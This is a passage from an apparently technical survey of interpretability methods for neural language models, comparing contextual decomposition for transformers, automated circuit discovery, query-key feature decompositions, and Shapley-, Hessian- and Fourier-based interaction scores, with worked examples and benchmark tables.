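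If the phrase adds nothing to the scores, every inside score is 0 and the inside weights are uniform. In the first layer, this happens at every position outside the phrase, regardless of where the head actually attends, because the query there comes entirely from the context.

Suppose the last position of a text reads three positions in the first layer, and the phrase in focus is "not", with a value of −2 (invented numbers). The inside weight on "not" is 1/3, whether the head attends to the word or ignores it:

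| Head's real weight on "not" | Credit with weights left whole (2024) | Credit with weights split (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1.80 | −0.67 |
| 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.67 |

In the second row, the head barely attends to "not", but the phrase is still credited with −0.67, and the context gets +0.63, which nearly cancels it. In later layers, the attending position may already contain information from the phrase. Its query then has an inside part, so the inside weights can differ from uniform.

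In an LSTM, if the phrase adds nothing to a gate, its share of the gate is 0, but the intercept's share still lets the phrase's own content through. In the original method, the intercept's share included a constant 0.5. The uniform weights play a similar role in attention, but they depend on the length of the text. With 300 positions instead of three, the inside weight on "not" would be 1/300 and its credit would be −0.007. Raising one attention weight also lowers the others, whereas an LSTM gate can open in one unit without closing in another.

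The 2024 rule resembles the interaction set IN, because it lets phrase content pass through an attention weight that the context determined. This seems the better choice for agreement, because the position that has to produce the verb must find "boys" with its own query, and the 2025 rule would count that step as context. Unlike the 2024 rule, the 2025 rule can credit a phrase with directing attention, but only when the query and the key both contain something from the phrase.

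Hsu and colleagues tested phrase scores only with the 2024 rule. On BERT, it scored phrases such as "a beautiful madness" as strongly positive and "doesn't offer much besides" as strongly negative. In a study, eleven graduate students were better at identifying the more accurate of two models with CD-T than with LIME or SHAP, two popular word-scoring methods. CD-T performed about as well as integrated gradients on film reviews and worse on news articles. These tests don't measure whether the method assigns interactions correctly.

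### Starting from a component

When using CD-T to explain what an attention head does, a researcher first has to choose which part of the head's output counts as β. Hsu and colleagues use the part they "hypothesize" to matter, which is often the output's deviation from its mean, with the mean as γ. CD-T then carries both parts forward to the component or logit the researcher wants to explain.

The mean depends on which texts are used. One of their test tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For this task, they average over sentences in which random names replace the three names. A head that responds only to the sentence pattern and outputs 5 every time then has a β of 0. If they had averaged over ordinary text, where the same head might output 1, its β would be 4.

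The researcher chooses what to search for before the automatic search begins. The random names remove the information about which name occurs twice and keep most of the rest, so the search finds heads that respond to the removed information. CD-T is therefore partly hypothesis-driven, even though it needs no training and works from the model's ordinary run.

### Searching for a circuit

The search works backwards from the logits, first scoring every earlier attention head by its effect on them. The highest-scoring heads join the circuit and become the next targets, and the process repeats back to the input. In the revised version, a greedy pruning step then removes unnecessary heads from the circuit.

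The score of a source $s$ for a set of targets $R$ is the average absolute size of the inside part that reaches them:

$$H(s,R) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{n=1}^{D}|\beta_n|$$

where $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_D$ are the entries of the inside parts of all the targets, taken together. Because the formula uses absolute values, it finds heads that work against the correct answer as well as heads that support it. On IOI, the first round found both the "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and the "negative name movers", which push against it.

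Several practical choices affect the result. The search divides each score by its layer's average, because the typical size of scores varies between layers. It also needs a cut-off, and Hsu and colleagues have not found one that works for every task. To keep the numbers stable when β and γ have opposite signs in an entry, the method sets one to 0 and the other to their sum. If β is 2 and γ is −3, for example, the pair could become 0 and −1, which preserves the total but removes β's contribution of 2.

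The attention rule may also undervalue some heads. Wang and colleagues, who traced the IOI circuit by hand in 2023, describe "S-inhibition heads" that steer the name movers away from the repeated name by changing the query at the last position. The keys at the names do not contain this signal, so the 2025 rule assigns the resulting change in attention to γ. The search still found three of these heads, which suggests that their influence also reaches the name movers by another route, perhaps through the value at the last position. Hsu and colleagues reported similar patterns when they scored the effects on queries, keys and values separately.

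### Comparing the search with circuits found by hand

The 2024 experiments compared CD-T with path patching, which replaces a head's output and measures the effect in two runs of the model per head. CD-T needs only one. On a BERT classifier for prostate pathology reports, building one level of the circuit took 1 hour 52 minutes with CD-T and 3 hours 37 minutes with path patching. The CD-T circuit recovered 46.0% of the correct class's logit and the path patching circuit 41.9%, but the first had 30 heads and the second only 18. This is not good evidence that CD-T chooses better heads. (Random circuits of the same sizes recovered about 1%.)

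The revised version uses three tasks for which other researchers had already identified circuits. GPT-2 small performs IOI and "greater-than", where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. For the third task, a four-layer transformer without MLPs predicts the next variable name in a docstring, the text that documents a Python function.

Hsu and colleagues compared CD-T with two automatic methods, ACDC and EAP. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of all such removals at once. They measured each method's agreement with the manual circuits by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen head from the manual circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head from outside it. CD-T averaged 97%, higher than both baselines. The manual greater-than circuit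 contains eight of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so at 97% each of the eight would rank, on average, below about four of the other 136. They also report that CD-T cut search time from hours to seconds.

A high ROC AUC shows that CD-T's circuits closely match those that earlier researchers found manually, but the manual circuits are themselves hypotheses about the model. For example, Heimersheim and Janiak first proposed a circuit of eight heads for the docstring task, then found that adding three more improved it. CD-T's circuit contains five of the original eight heads, all three later additions, and one head from neither list. Hsu and colleagues used the original eight as the correct answer, so the three additions counted as mistakes. The IOI circuit is probably incomplete too. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of it and found considerable detail that earlier studies had missed,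 including information about redundant paths.

Running the circuits tests them independently of the manual answer. The next table compares how well each preserves the model's behaviour when mean values replace all the other heads. For greater-than, the score is the probability of years that are late enough minus the probability of years that are too early. For docstrings, it is the correct name's logit minus the highest logit among the other names.

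| | Full model | Manual circuit | CD-T circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, score | 0.817 | 0.768 | 0.761 |
| Greater-than, correct | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Docstring, score | 3.661 | 2.884 | 3.235 |
| Docstring, correct | 100% | 54% | 57% |

CD-T roughly matches the manual circuits. Its docstring circuit does slightly better than the original eight heads but worse than Heimersheim and Janiak's enlarged circuit, which scores 3.524 and gets 66% correct. The greater-than results keep every MLP, so they show only that a few attention heads are enough when the rest of the network is intact. The score without any attention heads would help us judge this, but the paper reports −2.095 for both tasks. The greater-than score is a difference between two probabilities, which cannot be below −1, so that figure looks like a copying error.

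Hsu and colleagues also compared their circuits with random ones containing up to 60% of the original model, and found their own 80% more faithful. This rules out the possibility that almost any set of heads would work. But the test is easy to pass, since a random circuit can be unfaithful just because it lacks one essential head, and many different good circuits would pass.

### Learning which components to keep

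CD-T and its baselines score components one at a time, or estimate the effect of doing so. This can underestimate the importance of two heads that do the same job, because removing one does little damage unless the other is removed too. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training a score for every component while varying many of them together.

They give the model two inputs, a base prompt and a counterfactual prompt with a different answer. Each component then outputs a mixture of what it would compute on the base prompt and the value it had on the counterfactual one:

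$$h^* = \alpha\,h_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{counterfactual}}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma(S + c_k)$$

Here $S$ is the component's learned score. At each training step, the method draws a budget $k$ at random and chooses $c_k$ so that all the αs sum to $k$. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its answer to the base prompt. Because the budget varies, training produces one ranking that works for small and large circuits, with each smaller circuit nested inside the larger ones.

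In September 2026, the method ranked first on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. These scores are hard to interpret as faithfulness, because the benchmark measures how much of the model's logit difference a circuit preserves, averaged over circuit sizes. Circuits that exactly reproduced the full model's difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the logit difference in favour of the correct answer is much larger in the partial circuits than in the full model, and Arora and colleagues trained their scores to maximise this difference.

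Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit, so they add another measure, compactness, which tracks how often the correct answer still has the higher logit and gives more weight to small circuits. On compactness, their method either scores highest or falls slightly below integrated gradients, depending on the kind of component. This advantage is smaller but easier to interpret.

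Their extended tests include four subject-verb agreement tasks on Llama-3.1-8B. Each task pairs a prompt with one that requires the other verb form, so a good ranking identifies components that carry the difference between singular and plural. Like the noun swaps in GPT-2, these tasks cannot show whether the singular is a default for the model.

### Which features attract attention

A ranking of heads says little about why a head attends to one word instead of another. Attention scores are well suited to this question because, before softmax, a score is just a product of a query and a key. If we write each vector as a sum of learned features, we can multiply out the product exactly, as in the LSTM's gates. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the result as

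$$s = \sum_i\sum_j z_i z_j\, s_{ij} + (\text{intercept terms})$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the strengths of a feature on the query side and one on the key side, and $s_{ij}$ is a fixed number for how strongly the head connects them. With real features there is also an error term, since they do not reproduce the vectors perfectly.

The 2025 version of CD-T sorts these same products into two groups. The list of feature pairs keeps each product separate, so nobody has to decide in advance which products belong to the phrase.

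Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found two groups of heads that attend to "banana" from the position of the colour word. A "yellow" feature combined with a "banana" feature raised the attention score in what they call concordance heads and lowered it in discordance heads. Combining "red" with "banana" had the opposite effects.

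These effects come from pairs of words. As with the mixed gate terms for "not interesting", the 2025 version of CD-T would count such a product as inside only if both words were in focus.

Kamath and colleagues then tested the explanation by weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the queries of these heads only. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger intervention. The intervention results are stronger evidence than the decomposition alone, which would produce a list of feature pairs even if the later layers did not use the head's output.

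*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a related result in a model trained to use fewer attention connections. On a prompt that asks for the opposite of "large", five key-query pairs carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". The keys responded to features for both "opposite" and "large", which agrees with what Kamath and colleagues had found for antonyms.

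The list explains attention scores, but the head uses weights, which softmax computes from the scores at all positions. A position with a high score can therefore receive little attention if another position scores higher. The same softmax step gave CD-T its uniform weights. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that most affect the weights. The lists can also be long. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tried to summarise attention with short rules, which worked for some features but not for others.

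### Naming the features in advance

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead start from features they defined themselves. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B Instruct with text that places nine objects in lettered boxes and asks, for example, which box holds the jam. The model might find the box by its place in the order or by the word "jam" itself. To find the directions that encode order, they averaged the products of queries and keys over boxes whose place matched the queried object's, then subtracted the average over boxes whose place did not. They found the directions that encode the word in the same way.

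The researchers can then write each attention score as a sum of three parts, one for order, one for the word, and a remainder that neither explains. Swapping the order and word information between two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. In a separate experiment on categories such as fruits and animals, swapping the category information did not move all the attention, so those heads must also use information the researchers had not identified.

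When the order and word directions overlap, Lee and colleagues assign the shared part to order by removing order from the query first. Removing the word first would assign the shared part to the word instead, without changing the total score.

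## How can interactions be measured from inputs and outputs alone?

Most of the methods in this section remove some words from the input, run the model again and compare the scores. They need only the model's outputs, not the weights and internal states that contextual decomposition and the attention methods above require, so the same code works on an LSTM, a transformer or a commercial model available only through an API.

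The starting point is the four-term difference from the worked example, which gave −1.2 for "not interesting" in Network A. In a longer text, the result depends on which of the other words are present. If $T$ is the set of other words left in place, the difference is

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)$$

A pair of words in a forty-word review has about 275 billion possible sets $T$. The methods differ in which of these sets they evaluate, and some never subtract the effects of the single words.

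### Scoring a group as a whole

Group ablation removes a pair of words from the full text and records how much the score changes:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all without } i \text{ and } j)$$

This takes one run for the full text and one for each pair of words, or 781 runs for a forty-word text. The result for each pair is a group contribution, because it still includes the effects of the single words.

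*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, which detects interactions and scores them in separate steps. To detect interactions, it computes $\delta_{ij}$ with every other word present and again with every other word absent, then averages the squares. Squaring makes positive and negative surpluses count equally. (The published formula also divides by the distance between each word and its baseline.) Some runs serve several pairs, so testing every pair among forty words takes 1,642 runs.

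The method then merges overlapping pairs. If "not" interacts with "bad" and "bad" interacts with "film", all three words form one set. Merging can chain together a large part of a sentence, so the sets depend on how many of the top-ranked pairs one decides to keep. Each set $I$ finally receives the score

$$\phi(I) = v(I) - v(\text{none})$$

which is again a group contribution.

Tsang and colleagues deliberately left the single-word effects in their scores. Suppose "bad" scores −0.8, "awful" −0.9 and the two together −1.0 (invented numbers). The surplus is +0.7, because the second word adds little to the first. They argue that a positive score for the pair makes no sense to a reader and that it should be negative. But the surplus correctly measures redundancy, while a score that includes the single-word effects measures the pair's combined effect, so the two don't conflict. Their argument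 is also about plausibility, since it appeals to what readers expect.

Group ablation and Archipelago can disagree about the same words because they use opposite contexts. Take "not very bad", and suppose the whole phrase scores +0.3, "not" alone −0.2, "very bad" alone −0.9 and an empty input 0. Group ablation removes "very bad" from the full phrase and gives it 0.3 − (−0.2) = +0.5. Archipelago's score for the same two words is −0.9, because it measures them without "not". (Its detection step might well merge all three words, which would avoid the question.)

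### Averaging the surplus over contexts

The Shapley interaction index uses every possible context. It treats the pair as one item, puts that item and the other words in a random order, and computes $\delta_{ij}$ with only the earlier words present. The average over all orders is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\delta_{ij}(T)$$

where $n$ is the number of words in the text and $t$ the number in $T$. The result equals the Shapley value of "not" when "interesting" is always present, minus its Shapley value when "interesting" is always absent. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that this is the only index that satisfies a certain set of reasonable conditions, but that the scores for words and pairs do not add up to the model's output.

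Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, changed the definition to make them add up. They order all the words separately and let $T$ be the words that come before both members of the pair:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T} \binom{n-1}{t}^{-1}\delta_{ij}(T)$$

Each single word receives only its effect on an otherwise empty input.

The two indices agree unless three or more words interact. Suppose the three words of the idiom "over the top" together score −0.6, while no single word or pair has any effect. The Shapley interaction index gives each of the three pairs −0.3, for a total of −0.9. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair −0.2, which adds up to the correct −0.6.

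This overcounting also distorts the scores of single words. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider three inputs that each contribute 1, plus a three-way effect of $c$. They subtract the pair scores from the Shapley values to recover each input's individual contribution, and report $1 - c/3$. Their formula actually gives $1 + c/3 - c/2 = 1 - c/6$. The correct value is 1, so their criticism still holds.

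Averaging can also cancel out an interaction. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of three positive words are present, and 0 otherwise. When the third word is absent, the other two have a surplus of +1 because both are needed, but when it is present, their surplus is −1 because either one is enough. The Shapley interaction index weights these two contexts equally and returns zero for every pair. The Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to the context without the third word and returns ⅓.

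Both indices return a surplus, and calculating either one exactly requires the model's score for every subset of the words. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, so fourteen words need 16,384 runs. Sampling random orders takes fewer runs but is less precise. For film reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues instead used integrated gradients to pick out a few influential words and computed the index for those words only. This first step could miss a word whose effects cancel across contexts, even though such a word may interact strongly.

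They applied this to a convolutional network. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation interaction was 0.778 of the total change in score. In another review, the opening "A" had almost no effect alone, but its interaction with "crisp" was 0.48 of the total. They suggest that "crisp" counts for more at the beginning of a review. Testing that explanation would require moving the phrase, because the interaction value shows only that the network used the two words together.

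### Second derivatives

Hessian methods replace the removal of a word with a very small change to it. The Hessian is the table of a function's second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes as another input moves. Jumelet and Zuidema write the interaction as

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \left[\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right]^2$$

A word enters the network as a vector, so a pair of words has many such derivatives, and the method has to combine them into one number. It also requires access to the network's derivatives, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

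ReLU networks are a problem for this approach. If a ReLU receives 2 from one word and −3 from another, the surplus is 0 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −2. But a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it doesn't exist. The Hessian therefore does not detect the interaction.

Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, applies integrated gradients to its own output. For two different inputs and a baseline $b$, this works out as

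$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(b+\alpha\beta(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

This method covers more than the immediate neighbourhood of the input, but it still needs second derivatives, so a ReLU network has to be modified first. It also captures less than the full surplus. For $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the surplus is 1. The double integral gives ¼ in each direction, or ½ in total. The method assigns the other ½ to the two inputs as individual effects, although neither has any effect alone. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show that the share of the interaction assigned to individual effects can be larger, reaching five ninths for $x_1x_2^2$.

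| Method | Returns | Cost for all pairs of 14 words |
|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | group contribution, in the full text | 92 runs |
| Archipelago, detection | squared surplus, in two contexts | 212 runs |
| Archipelago, set score | group contribution, with all other words absent | at most one more run per set |
| Shapley interaction index | surplus, averaged over contexts | 16,384 runs |
| Shapley-Taylor index | surplus, with more weight on short contexts | 16,384 runs |
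| Hessian | squared interaction for very small changes | second derivatives at one point |
| Integrated Hessians | part of the surplus | second derivatives at many points |

### What to put in place of a missing word

All of these scores except the plain Hessian depend on the baseline. It can be a fixed replacement, such as a vector of zeros or a special token for padding, masked words or unknown words, or an average over many replacements drawn from real text. Jumelet and Zuidema point out that any replacement can be used with any of the formulas based on removal.

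Fixed replacements can create false interactions. "Slow" alone scored −0.4, "dull" alone scored −0.5, and the two together scored −0.9, so there was no surplus. Suppose the model was never trained on an input made only of padding and happens to give it +0.3 instead of 0. The surplus becomes −0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = +0.3, and the pair now seems partly redundant, even though only the score for the padding has changed. The four-term difference removes errors from unfamiliar inputs only if they happen to cancel.

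This also matters for Archipelago's detection step, which leaves out contexts where some of the other words are present and some absent. Tsang and colleagues justify leaving them out by assuming that real words do not form special interactions with meaningless replacements. A model that behaves erratically on text with some words replaced would violate that assumption.

We can sample replacements for removed words to fit the words that remain, or sample them independently of those words. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 when "Angeles" is present and 0 otherwise. We remove "Angeles" from "Los Angeles" and sample a replacement that fits "Los". Say this returns "Angeles" 90% of the time, but almost never does when both words are removed. The average score for "Los" alone is then 0.9, and the surplus is about 1 − 0.9 − 1 + 0 = −0.9. The pair appears strongly redundant, although the model never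 uses "Los".

If the replacement ignores "Los", the surplus is correctly zero, but the model has to process phrases such as "Los banana". *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes a related point about the Shapley-Taylor index, which is guaranteed to give no credit to what the model's function does not use only if replacements ignore the remaining words. Jumelet and Zuidema also cite the causal argument that removing a word is an intervention and should therefore break its connection to the rest of the text. Ignoring the remaining words seems right for measuring what the model computes, provided the model can handle the resulting text.

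### Reaching long inputs with SPEX

To search long texts, *SPEX* writes the model's score as a sum with one term for every subset of words:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. In Network A, the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, 0.4 for "not", −0.1 for "interesting" and −0.3 for the pair. The surplus is four times the pair's coefficient, or −1.2. In a longer text, four times the pair's coefficient is the surplus averaged over all contexts with equal weight. The Shapley indices can also be calculated from these coefficients, so SPEX is a faster way to estimate existing scores rather than a new definition of interaction.

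A text of 300 words has $2^{300}$ coefficients. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones involve few words, usually fewer than five. It then proceeds in three steps.

First, it runs the model on 256 versions of the text, chosen so that the coefficients combine into 256 sums, or bins. Each bin is the sum of an enormous number of coefficients, but if only about a hundred are large, many bins will contain just one large coefficient.

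Next, the method identifies the words that coefficient belongs to. It repeats the 256 runs with a fixed group of words switched, so that those that were present become absent and those that were absent become present. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words, so each repetition shows whether that number is odd or even. Three well-chosen groups can identify one word out of eight, and sets of up to five words need roughly five times as many groups. The groups come from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, so the method can identify the set even when small coefficients in the same bin make a few of the results wrong.

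Finally, SPEX subtracts the coefficient it has found from every bin that contains it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so SPEX keeps searching until it can identify no more coefficients.

The whole procedure uses three independent designs, so a 300-word review takes 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 runs, and a 1,000-word review takes 43,008. The number of runs grows slowly with length but is high even for short inputs. At 14 words, the standard setting requires 21,504 runs, more than the 16,384 subsets that exist, so one might as well test every subset for inputs that short.

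### How accurate is it?

*SPEX* measures accuracy by removing words at random and checking how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's new score. The measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The table gives results for a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. The comparison method, LIME, gives each word one fixed score and does not model interactions.

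| Words in review | LIME | SPEX | Coefficients found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 370 |
| 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 150 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 114 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 86 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |

Interactions clearly improve the predictions at every length. Surprisingly, the last column shows that the longest reviews have the fewest coefficients, and fewer coefficients than words. This is probably because SPEX recovers only the strongest effects in long reviews, not because long reviews contain fewer effects. That explanation would also fit the falling accuracy.

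The results are weaker for question answering with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On passages of 256 to 511 words from DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic, R² was 0.48 for SPEX and 0.43 for LIME. On HotpotQA, where each input is a whole sentence, an older method that lists all groups of up to three inputs did better than SPEX on passages of 16 to 31 sentences (0.72 against 0.67), but it becomes too slow for longer passages.

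These figures come from tests on unusual text. The tests replace each word by an "unknown" token with probability one half, so nearly all the test versions of a 300-word review keep between 125 and 175 of its words. A high R² shows that the coefficients predict the model's response to such fragments, but it is less direct evidence about the model's response to the intact review.

In one case study, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was given a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the people on the track, so nobody needs to pull the lever. It was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the problem's last sentence, a harmless remark about not having stretched, while many words there had positive Shapley values. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which supports the SPEX result.

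### When interactions are not sparse

If many coefficients are large, they share bins and their signs mix, so SPEX cannot tell which sets they belong to. By a rough calculation, if large coefficients fall at random into 256 bins, each has a 73% chance of being alone in its bin when there are 82 of them, but only a 2% chance when there are 1,000. The subtraction step can untangle some shared bins, but only after SPEX has found a coefficient to subtract. *SPEX* acknowledges that the method can fail without sparsity. A low R² is a useful warning that it has failed.

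ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, drops the coding scheme. It removes random words, records the model's scores, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict them. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree might check for "never" and then, if it is present, check for "fails", which encodes an interaction between the two words. An exact procedure converts the trained trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 of these are enough to keep most of the accuracy.

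At its smallest setting, ProxySPEX needs about 4,900 runs for a 300-word review. Butler and colleagues report that its predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a model with only single-word effects. With DistilBERT, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX for the same accuracy. The saving in time is smaller than the saving in runs because training the trees also takes time.

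The trees rely on the pattern described earlier, in which strong interactions contain strong smaller groups. Part of this pattern comes from the Fourier representation. In "over the top", only the three words together had any effect, yet all eight Fourier coefficients are the same size. So the hierarchy Butler and colleagues measured does not show that "over the" has a surplus of its own.

Double negation is harder for trees. Suppose one "not" turns a positive sentence negative and a second turns it positive again. Neither has any effect when averaged over whether the other is present, so a tree that picks one word at a time gains nothing by starting with either. SPEX could identify the pair directly. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten interactions of five words each and no smaller groups, even though the interactions were sparse.

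### Does one word change the other more?

We would normally say that "not" changes "interesting", and not the reverse. The surplus cannot express this, because exchanging $i$ and $j$ leaves it the same. Baniecki and colleagues look for a direction by asking how one word changes another word's *attribution*. They keep word $i$ in the text, add and remove the other words, and compute the Shapley value of word $j$ with the attribution of $i$ as the score. They call the result a meta-attribution. For a two-word text, it reduces to

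$$\varphi_{j\to i} = \phi_i(\text{both present}) - \phi_i(i \text{ alone})$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of $i$ under any method the researcher chooses.

With Shapley values in Network A, "not" scores −0.2 alone and −0.8 with "interesting", a change of −0.6. "Interesting" scores +0.8 alone and +0.2 with "not", also a change of −0.6. Each change is half the surplus. Baniecki and colleagues prove that Shapley values always split the surplus equally, and that the two halves add up to the Shapley-Taylor index.

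Gradient-based attributions can give different values for the influence of $x_1$ on $x_2$ and the influence of $x_2$ on $x_1$. For the interaction $x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients attributes ⅔ of the effect to $x_2$ and ⅓ to $x_1$, so the meta-attributions are ⅔ for the influence of $x_1$ on $x_2$ and ⅓ for the reverse. For $x_1x_2$, both are ½. But the two functions give identical outputs whenever each input is 0 or 1, so a test that only removes words cannot distinguish them. The difference between the two directions comes from inputs between 0 and 1, where a word is partly present, and such inputs never occur in ordinary text.

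Baniecki and colleagues applied AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, to the language model Gemma 3. In a medical prompt, the presence of "embolism" increased the attribution of "pulmonary", while the presence of "pulmonary" decreased the attribution of "embolism". This difference may reflect how the model processes the phrase, but it may also reflect the attribution method, which divides a score among the words and so can give "pulmonary" a larger share by giving "embolism" a smaller one. Baniecki and colleagues describe the language experiments as a qualitative look at a few prompts and say that a rigorous comparison would need tests of faithfulness.

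## Do interaction scores recover structure that is known to be there?

The methods in the previous section can give the same pair of words very different scores, and nobody knows which interactions an ordinary language model uses. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore built networks whose interactions they could be fairly sure of. They invented small languages with strict rules, trained networks to tell valid strings from invalid ones, and checked whether each method gave its highest scores to the symbols that the rules connect.

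### Networks trained to perfection

Each invalid string is a valid one with a small change, so a network cannot succeed by noticing that a string looks odd overall. The networks were LSTMs with a single layer of 20 units, and all of them reached 100% accuracy on both the training strings and a separate test set. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that only a network that relies on the rules can do this. They call such a network a "grey box", because the training data indicate what it must use even though nobody has traced its calculations. (They saw similar results with transformers.)

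To compare the methods, they rank each symbol's interactions with all the others and look up the rank of the correct partner. The *Average Relative Rank* (ARR) is

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{I}} \frac{R_{ij}}{R_{\max}}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the list of pairs that the rules connect, $R_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ among the interactions of $i$, counting from 0 for the lowest, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible rank. In the string "([])()", for example, the first bracket's partner is the fourth. Its row of interaction scores might look like this (invented numbers):

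| | 2nd "[" | 3rd "]" | 4th ")" | 5th "(" | 6th ")" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the first bracket | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Rank | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The partner ranks 3 out of a possible 4, so this row scores 0.75. The ARR is the average over all such rows. It is 1 if the correct partner always ranks highest and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

### Two symbols that must match

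In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random. With the alphabet a, b and c, "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. Validity depends only on whether the first two symbols match, so a good method should always rank their interaction highest. The next table compares baselines made of zero vectors, symbols from other valid strings, and symbols from invalid strings.

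| Method | Zeros | Valid strings | Invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

With the same network and rule, Archipelago goes from well below chance to perfect, and Integrated Hessians does the reverse. Only the two Shapley indices identify the pair with both kinds of sampled strings. The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scores 0.93.

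Archipelago keeps two of the original symbols and replaces everything else, so its result depends on the replacements. If they come from an invalid string, putting back the original "aa" makes the string valid, which few other pairs can do. If they come from a valid string such as "bbcac", the string is valid both before and after "aa" is put back, so the score for the correct pair is zero.

Group ablation should have the same problem. Replacing the first two symbols with another matching pair leaves the string valid, so the published formula gives the correct pair a score of zero and should rank it last. However, Jumelet and Zuidema report a perfect 1.00. Their code may also subtract the effects of the single symbols, which would turn the group contribution into a surplus and put the correct pair first, but they do not say so.

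### Matching brackets

A harder language consists of correctly nested strings of round and square brackets, up to 20 symbols long. Every bracket has a partner, which may be far away. Jumelet and Zuidema tried more baselines on this language, including one that swaps the bracket types, so that "(" becomes "[" and ")" becomes "]".

| Method | Zeros | Types swapped | Random brackets, by frequency | Samples that ignore the remaining brackets | Samples that fit the remaining brackets |
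|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | | | |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | | | |

The Shapley interaction index is barely better than chance with zeros but perfect with swapped brackets. To see why, suppose the network outputs 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one. Swapping one bracket of a matching pair makes the string invalid, and swapping the other one too makes it valid again. With all the other brackets in place, the four-term difference for partners is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. If the two brackets are not partners, swapping both leaves the string invalid, so the difference is only 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

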